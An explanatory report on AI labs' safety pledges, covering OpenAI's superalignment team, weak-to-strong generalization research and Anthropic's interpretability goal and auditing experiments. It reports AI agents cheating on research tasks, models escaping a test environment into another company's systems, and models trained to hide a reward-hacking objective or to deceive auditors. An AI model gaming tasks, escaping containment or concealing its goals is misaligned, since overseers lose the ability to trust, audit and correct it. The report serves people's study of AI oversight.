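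Mowshowitz added that if he had to follow a plan like OpenAI's, he would start by trying to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. The superalignment team tried this in its first paper, published that December.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to supervise a large one, as a stand-in for a person supervising a superhuman model, because superhuman models did not exist. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task.

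1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy, the weak performance. This model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They fine-tuned the large model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do. This accuracy is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

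PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the small model gets 60% of answers right, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels gets 75%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

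Burns and colleagues hoped for a PGR above 0 because a large model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. Even flawed labels might be enough to show it which task to do, and it would not need them to learn how. The PGR could still be 0, because training rewards the large model for reproducing the small model's labels, including the mistakes.

The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. The researchers then rewarded the large model during training for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with its supervisor's labels. For the largest model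 with the smallest supervisor, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when the supervisor and the student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Training in steps, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one, improved the results.

The weakest results came from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions to train the chatbot. PGR on this data was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers reached 30% to 40% only by also stopping the training at the best moment, which they found using correct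 answers that a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

The method therefore did worst on the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They presented their improvements as proofs of concept because none worked in every setting. Publishing the poor figures with the good ones also made it easier for OpenAI to change direction later, since outside researchers already knew where the method fell short.

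Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why even these results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so they may copy a human supervisor more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model. GPT-4's training data also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, whereas a superhuman model will have no superhuman examples to learn from. In an experiment that partly answered this second concern, an image model that had seen no labels in its original training still did much better than the older, weaker model that supervised it.

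The researchers could check the large model against correct answers, but at Burns's talk on the work a few days before the paper came out, an audience member asked how anyone would know that a superhuman model had generalized as its supervisors intended. Burns called this a really important question and left most of it to future work. He suggested checking whether the labels were compatible with several very different ways of generalizing, and not trusting the result if they were.

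### The agenda outside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post that accompanied the paper, announced the release of the company's code and a $10 million grants programme. According to *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI ran the programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Weak-to-strong generalization came first in the list of topics, followed by interpretability and scalable oversight.

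In his talk, Burns had also promised more than $2 million in prizes for work building on the paper. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI put that money into the grants instead. This is a very small example of an openly revised commitment.

Other researchers quickly took up the subject. They could study it without access to a frontier lab, using any two models of different strength, and the PGR gave them a common score. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites papers that extend the idea to image models, reasoning and debate between AI systems. This research kept growing after OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024.

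Burns and colleagues had noticed that a strong model can learn its supervisor's mistakes, and much of the later research has dealt with this problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the strong model's errors. These limits depend mainly on the weak model's quality and on what the training rewards, and too much training makes the strong model fit the weak model's bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model decide when it needs a label from the weak model. The method worked in the paper's experiments, but the strong and weak models differed only in size, and future models may also be better than their supervisors at reasoning and planning.

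*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines a more worrying failure, "blind-spot deception", in which a strong model is confidently wrong in just those cases where its supervisor is unsure. An average score such as the PGR could conceal this problem, because two systems can perform about equally well overall but make errors on different cases.

The closest continuation of the 2023 plan was at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do the research on weak-to-strong supervision. The team included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the original paper at OpenAI. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of predicting which chat answers people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about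 $18,000. The OpenAI team had done worst on this kind of task, although the models the agents trained were far smaller than GPT-4.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) but less well on coding (0.47). The second-best method made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak model and instructed the strong one to pick that answer. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

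By the spring of 2026, AI agents could do some alignment research better than people, roughly when Leike had hoped they would. But Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The study left open whether people could trust automated researchers whose work they couldn't score.

The study also suggests that the agenda did not depend on OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had no obligation to keep OpenAI's promises, yet it pursued much the same idea with some of the same people. Leike may have been attached to a plan he had helped devise, as research on escalation of commitment would suggest, but the results also gave him good reason to continue.

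In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. In an experiment close to the succession of researchers that Leike had described in 2023, the company then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the work on the ten failures. Anthropic cautioned that its tests covered only narrow, known failures, and it had not checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

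## How the superalignment pledge ended, and how it was later described

OpenAI closed the superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The company did not withdraw the compute pledge, but its executives began to describe it as a broader promise about AI safety across the company.

### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike, was on the board, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Kahn reports that Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until the following May. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the superalignment team's work, although some journalists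 had written that he was still leading the team remotely.

The directors gave reasons other than the team's compute for dismissing Altman. Several of them testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Among them, Helen Toner said there was no single cause and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He must therefore already have been considering it in July 2023, when OpenAI announced that he would lead the superalignment team, which depended on his cooperation with Altman.

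Outsiders would have had trouble seeing that the team was in difficulty. It published its weak-to-strong paper and launched its $10 million grants programme in December 2023, weeks after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

### The resignations

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever left on good terms, at least in public, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

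In posts on X, Leike criticized OpenAI and wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He called the research crucial and said it was getting harder to do, but he did not say it had failed.

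That same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into the company's other research. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it would reassign them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in their reply and said the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work as its models improved. They wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and spend less effort on theoretical ways to make much more powerful ones safe. If he was right, the company had changed its research agenda as well as its organisation. Altman and Brockman did not present this as a change or cite any result that had led to it.

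Later that month, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee that included Altman. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one. But the committee's job was to advise on safety decisions for OpenAI's projects, whereas the superalignment team had been set up to do research. Altman had left the committee by September.

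### Fortune's evidence on compute

Four days after Leike explained his resignation, Kahn published the most detailed account of what had happened to the 20%. About six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told him that the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that it received far less than OpenAI had promised.

Researchers who needed more compute between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to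 Kahn's requests for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, and some attributed this to the loss of Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. In the first account, the team got its compute through Sutskever's standing in the company, while in the second it ran short despite his standing. The public promise did little to secure compute in either account.

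All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the pledge covered four years and the team lasted only ten months. If OpenAI had spread the compute evenly, it would have supplied a little over 4% in that time, and nobody had given the team a schedule that ruled out a slower start. Leike had also said in 2023 that other teams might use some of the compute. The sources did not tell Kahn exactly how much the team had received, so his readers could not compare the real figure with 4%.

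The refusals are stronger evidence, because a company that meant to deliver most of the compute later might be expected to grant some requests in the meantime, or at least to tell the team when the rest would come. Leike's complaint, made under his own name, supports the sources on this point. He would probably have known if other teams had been using the missing compute for the same purpose.

The sources might have had reasons to exaggerate, since most people feel their own project deserves more resources. They also took a risk by speaking, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision to take back shares, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its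 exit paperwork.

### From superintelligence to AI safety

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", citing the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article. They also asked what steps the company was taking if so, and what share of its compute safety research was getting if not.

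The senators had misstated the pledge. They left out that it covered only compute secured by July 2023, which made it sound much larger. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, a broader goal that made the pledge easier to keep.

OpenAI replied on 31 July in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that the company had promised at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over "a multi-year period", and that it continued to uphold this commitment. He added that OpenAI had always meant it to cover safety work "happening across our company", not only one team's. The next day Altman made much the same point in a post on X, which NDTV reproduced, but he did not mention when OpenAI had secured the compute.

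| Version | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured to date | Aligning superintelligence | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | 20% of computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | At least 20% of resources it "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

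Some critics accused OpenAI of rewriting history, saying that everyone, including people at the company, had understood the compute to be for the superalignment team. OpenAI has the stronger argument here, because its 2023 announcement and Leike's interview with Wiblin had both left room for other teams.

OpenAI's account of the purpose is much harder to defend. The 2023 pledge was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and OpenAI had explained why existing safety methods would not be enough for that. AI safety is a far broader category that includes stopping a chatbot from writing malware or insulting people, which a company has to do anyway to sell the chatbot. OpenAI could keep the broader promise by counting work it would have done without any pledge.

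Critics also objected that the amount was vague. In his answer to the senators, Kwon gave no figure for the compute used so far and no schedule for the rest. The phrase "had secured" is accurate, but few readers would realise that it meant a fixed quantity from a year earlier. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the promise as 20% of the company's computing resources, the same mistake that others had made in 2023. Altman's wording made this mistake even more likely. Taken literally, it promised a fifth of all the company's compute, which would be 40 times the original pledge in the invented example of fast-growing compute.

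The company therefore got credit for a large promise when it was bound, at most, by a small one. The omission may not have been deliberate, since an executive writing a short post can easily drop a qualification, and the senators had dropped it first. But OpenAI had known since the previous summer that people were misreading the pledge, and the senators' question gave it a chance to correct them.

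In August 2026, OpenAI gave another figure of about 20% for safety work, unrelated to the 2023 pledge. The month before, its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI also could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. OpenAI could count such monitoring towards the pledged 20% under the description it gave the senators, but under the original wording it would have to argue that monitoring today's models helps to solve the alignment of superintelligence.

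Under the original wording, OpenAI has until July 2027 to make up any shortfall, so nobody outside the company can yet show that it has broken the pledge.

### What became of the team and its ideas

Many of the researchers soon left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, said that summer that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained, a group wider than the superalignment team. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names several who had left, including Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner from the weak-to-strong paper and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated their departures. He described people "individually giving up", but acknowledged that he couldn't speak for all of them. He also said that some former members of the superalignment team were doing similar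 work elsewhere at OpenAI.

Leike and Kirchner went to Anthropic, where they later helped automate research on weak-to-strong supervision. Schulman also joined Anthropic, but by February 2025 he had moved to Thinking Machines, which Murati founded. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which he said would do "a new and different kind of research".

Other OpenAI safety teams changed leaders or closed, as the AI newsletter Obsolete recounted in April 2025. The Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's leader, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. In October, Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI, resigned and OpenAI disbanded his team. Mądry's successor had also left the role by April 2025, when OpenAI said it had distributed preparedness work across several teams.

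In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations as its head of safety was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team that month. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

The superalignment team can be roughly compared with OpenAI's Preparedness team. OpenAI set up both teams in the same year but promised Preparedness no share of compute, and even by the Financial Times's account Preparedness lasted far longer. The most likely reason is that OpenAI used Preparedness's tests when deciding whether a model was safe to release. The superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist, so OpenAI could close it without delaying a product. Two teams are too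 few to prove anything, but in this case being useful to the rest of the company seems to have protected a team better than a public promise did.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on Brundage's team, testified about its closure in the Musk trial. She said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards products and would find it hard to achieve its mission without the work those teams did, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. OpenAI's side asked her whether developing AI required enormous amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever told the court that the superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

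The trial did not settle what had happened to the 20%. In the parts of their testimony that these outlets reported, Campbell and Sutskever discussed the value of the safety teams but did not address whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the charity, so it does not show whether Kahn's sources were right.

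### Whether the pledge constrained OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders refused the superalignment team compute and closed it within a year, even though the company had given a number and a deadline, put its chief scientist in charge and recruited people for the work. This suggests that public commitments do not strongly lock labs in, since superalignment should otherwise have been hard to abandon.

OpenAI lost researchers, received bad press and had to answer questions from senators, and someone who believes in lock-in could point to this damage to its reputation. But nearly all of the public damage came after Leike's resignation, when the leaders had already been turning down requests for months. They could also have told themselves that no single refusal broke the pledge, because it had no schedule and they could always supply the compute later.

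In the earlier model, a lab that visibly drops its agenda loses R, set at 8. Suppose OpenAI's leaders thought that any one refusal had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a public scandal. The expected loss from that refusal would be 0.8, so they would refuse whenever another use of the chips was worth more than that. After enough refusals, a scandal becomes likely and the company loses the full 8, even though no one ever decided that dropping the agenda was worth losing 8. A pledge with a published annual minimum would make this harder, because a single decision would then clearly break it.

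The exit agreements probably made a scandal seem even less likely. Only OpenAI's staff knew where the compute was going, and those who left had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI told the senators that it would not enforce these agreements, except where the obligation was mutual. Leaders who quietly withhold resources from an announced project should therefore expect a greater risk of exposure now than in early 2024.

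Employees who want to hold the company to its promises also have to know what those promises are. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was kept in separate parts of the company, and wrote, "I could never really tell what we had promised". The 20% pledge was unusual because it included a widely known number. The pledge did not protect the research, but the number made the neglect much easier to expose. Kahn's sources could compare the team's treatment with it, and the senators asked about it first. Without a number, Leike's complaint about compute would have been one manager's word against another's.

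Some of the research continued at Anthropic, which had made no such pledge. OpenAI's announcement may have helped indirectly by drawing people and grant money into the field in 2023. But Leike and several of his colleagues were already working on alignment before the pledge.

None of this tests whether a pledge can keep a lab on a research agenda after the evidence has turned against it, because no decisive result came before the closure. The weak-to-strong experiments had produced mixed results, and OpenAI's leaders did not cite them as a reason to stop. The Decoder reported another theory, that management had come to think the danger from very advanced AI was exaggerated and had cut the team's resources to match. That would have been a judgment about the research, but OpenAI did not give this explanation, and two months later it told the senators that it still stood by the 20% commitment.

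## Anthropic's 2025 goal for interpretability by 2027

In April 2025, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that if researchers moved quickly, they had a real chance of understanding how AI models work internally before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. The essay gave Anthropic a research goal to reach by 2027, but the goal had no published budget.

### A goal for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

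Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said both in one sentence of a passage urging other researchers to join the field.

Separately, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would produce an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of them, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem with further training and scan the model again to check whether the treatment had worked.

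He did not explain exactly how the goal differed from the bet, and both involve reliably finding problems by looking inside a model. The goal is probably best read as an early version of the scan. On this reading, Anthropic would detect most problems by 2027, but would need several more years to diagnose them thoroughly in much more capable models.

The estimate of 5 to 10 years was a forecast of how fast the research would go, but the 2027 goal seems to be based more on when Anthropic would need the tools. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked.

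"By 2027" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, so Anthropic's deadline is either 31 December 2026 or 31 December 2027.

### How headlines changed the goal

Headlines in several news outlets made the goal sound much bigger. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, gave the actual goal in his first sentence and mentioned the 5-to-10-year timeline further down, but many people read only headlines. ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* also reported the goal correctly in the article, but its headline said Amodei aimed to "Understand AI Models by 2027", which attached the 2027 deadline to the more ambitious project.

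Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025) quoted Amodei as hoping for a world in which "we can say with high confidence what a model is thinking", a quotation that does not appear in the essay. ZME Science's *We don't know how AI works* called the MRI a "moonshot goal".

The image of a black box was already familiar. A month before the essay, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) had used it to describe the company's latest interpretability results. Amodei encouraged such headlines by writing about brain scans.

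This kind of coverage could raise R, the reputational damage from changing course, without Anthropic promising anything more. If the company could detect 70% of model problems by the end of 2027, it could reasonably say that it had met its goal, but someone who remembered only the headlines would see that nobody had decoded AI. If Anthropic instead decided that other methods were better at finding problems, the same person might conclude that it had given up on understanding its models.

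Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the research, suggested that neuroscientists consider moving into the field, and proposed that governments make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. A retreat by Anthropic would disappoint more people if many had followed this advice.

The effect may still be small. Journalists overlooked nearly all the missed emissions targets that Jiang and colleagues studied, and few readers will remember a technology story from April 2025. The researchers and job candidates whose opinion matters most to Anthropic are also more likely to have read the essay itself. Its terms "reliably", "most" and "model problems" are vague enough that the company could easily declare success.

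### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Amodei's optimism rested on a series of technical advances. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as wheels or cars. They could also see how some of these neurons worked together. A car neuron, for example, responded to wheel neurons being active below the car.

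Most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The reason is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. For example, a model with two neurons could represent three concepts by activating neuron 1 for the first, neuron 2 for the second, and both for the third. Neuron 1 is then active for two different concepts, so a researcher who looks only at that neuron can't tell which one is present. The pattern across both neurons still identifies the concept, as long as only one is present at a time.

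A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such patterns. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of "features", each of which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. In a common version, researchers train it to make this quantity as small as possible:

error in reproducing the original activity + λ × total activity of the features

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second rewards using few features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the invented model above, a successful autoencoder would find three features in two neurons. Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature and try to name the feature, or have another AI model do so.

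Anthropic found features for subtle ideas, such as music that expresses discontent. Its researchers could also strengthen or weaken features. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million are at most about 3% of them, and nobody knows whether they include the features that matter for safety.

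Researchers use features to identify which concepts are present in a model, and circuits to trace how it gets from one to the next. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature. "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". Tracing these steps shows that the model worked out the state before answering. Researchers also found circuits for planning rhymes in advance. But Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

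### The 2025 auditing experiment

Amodei admitted that knowing a model's concepts and circuits does not by itself make the model safer. His main evidence that interpretability could find problems was an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the researchers taught a version of Claude about a set of 52 invented biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers trained the model to exploit these biases for higher scores, and then to hide that objective when asked about it.

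Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights (the numbers that make it work) and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective despite a long search.

Interpretability was one of several methods that helped. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the hidden objective that were active even during innocuous conversations. Researchers also got results by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had been trained to conceal the objective only in its own replies, so it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user.

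The experiment could not show how much interpretability contributed, because the same teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data. Amodei wrote only that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on AI agents that played the same game. Agents can repeat an investigation many times from the same starting point, which people cannot do once they know the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. This conclusion supports Amodei's view, although the researchers had also used the game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

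That December, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the flawed model using the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Having the model write the user's messages no longer worked, but a ready-made sparse autoencoder contained a feature that became active when the model exploited several different biases, such as by recommending films for no reason or writing numbers with needless decimal places.

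But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In ordinary use, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, and an auditor could easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues said they did not know whether finding it would have led a team to the hidden objective.

### What the goal would require

Amodei did not give three things needed to judge whether Anthropic has met its goal: a list of model problems, a minimum share of them that the tools must detect, and a limit on how often the tools may flag harmless behaviour.

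The false-alarm rate matters more than it might seem. Suppose auditors check 1,000 behaviours in a new model, and 20 of them are problems. Their tools detect 70% of the problems and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless behaviours.

- The tools correctly flag 0.70 × 20 = 14 problems and miss 6.
- They wrongly flag 0.05 × 980 = 49 harmless behaviours.
- Of the 63 flags, 14 are real, or about 22%.

These tools detect "most" problems, but whether they do so "reliably" depends on what Anthropic wants them for. They would be very useful as a first filter, because staff could investigate 63 behaviours instead of 1,000. They would be much less useful for declaring the model safe, because the 937 unflagged behaviours would still contain 6 problems, possibly including the most dangerous one.

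Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 false flags, and nearly 60% of all flags would be real. If better training instead reduced the number of problems from 20 to 2, the original tools would produce about 50 false flags and only one or two true ones, so they would seem less trustworthy even though the models were safer.

Auditors can calculate a detection rate only when they know how many problems a model has, as they do when they have planted the problems themselves. In an ordinary model they can count only the problems that someone eventually finds, so Anthropic could report that it had detected most known problems while missing many unknown ones.

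### Nanda's objection and the replies

In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a personal post titled *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings. The post responds to an argument Nanda had once believed. According to this argument, researchers must look inside a model to find out whether it is safe, because a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal processes.

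Nanda thought this held tests of outward behaviour to a higher standard than interpretability. Sparse autoencoders make errors and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain many small, messy rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms.

The hardest problem he raised was proving that a model is not deceptive. Finding signs of deception is informative, but researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place. He doubted anyone could say how much of a model they would have to understand to rule out deception, whether 90% or 99.99%. A clever model might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools could not read it.

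He still wanted labs to invest in interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. It could provide checks on a model in use that take little compute, or help researchers find explanations for strange behaviour that they could then test in other ways. Wiblin wrote in an introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda that tools able to identify 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be a real help alongside other methods.

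This is closer to Anthropic's 2027 goal than the title of Nanda's post suggests. Nanda was asking for very high reliability against systems far more intelligent than people. Tools that detected 70% of problems in a 2027 model could meet Anthropic's goal but would fall far short of that standard. His argument is a stronger objection to the bet on an MRI for "even very advanced AI". He also corrected his post after noticing that Amodei had never claimed interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception.

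Some readers thought he was asking for too much. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for no more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. Nanda added that a superintelligent system might hide something in the part people thought they understood.

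Another reader argued that researchers only need to learn whether deception is common and increasing, or rare and decreasing, as each model helps to align the next, rather than find every deceptive mechanism. This test would be much easier, but it assumes that the tools do not miss more deception as models improve.

Several replies concerned probes, simple classifiers that each detect one thing in a model's internal activity. A reader pointed out that the research group Apollo had built probes that detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes exceeded 99% accuracy on new generations of models and in situations unlike those used to develop them.

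The best defence of interpretability was that tests with planted flaws may make behavioural methods look too good. AI companies train their products heavily to seem friendly, but researchers rarely do this with their test models, so a real product's internal activity might be a better guide than its answers. Another reader replied that some safety research already assumes a model's answers are untrustworthy and relies on showing that the model cannot do certain things.

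AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) was harsher, calling the returns on a decade of such research "roughly nonexistent". It argued that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a model that fills terabytes, and that any summary would leave out the unusual cases where danger often arises. It also noted that Google DeepMind had given sparse autoencoders lower priority that March after disappointing results.

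The critique came close to alleging lock-in. It argued that attention to the field depended too much on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers" and too little on results. But it offered no evidence that Anthropic's researchers privately agreed, and its author had helped to develop the rival approach it promoted, which studies broad patterns of activity rather than tracing individual mechanisms.

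### Later tests of auditing tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as the start of a text for the flawed model to continue. These tools did not look inside the flawed model.

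| Tools available to the agent | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models trained more heavily in concealment, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. Trying to make the models more honest was especially harmful, because they often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

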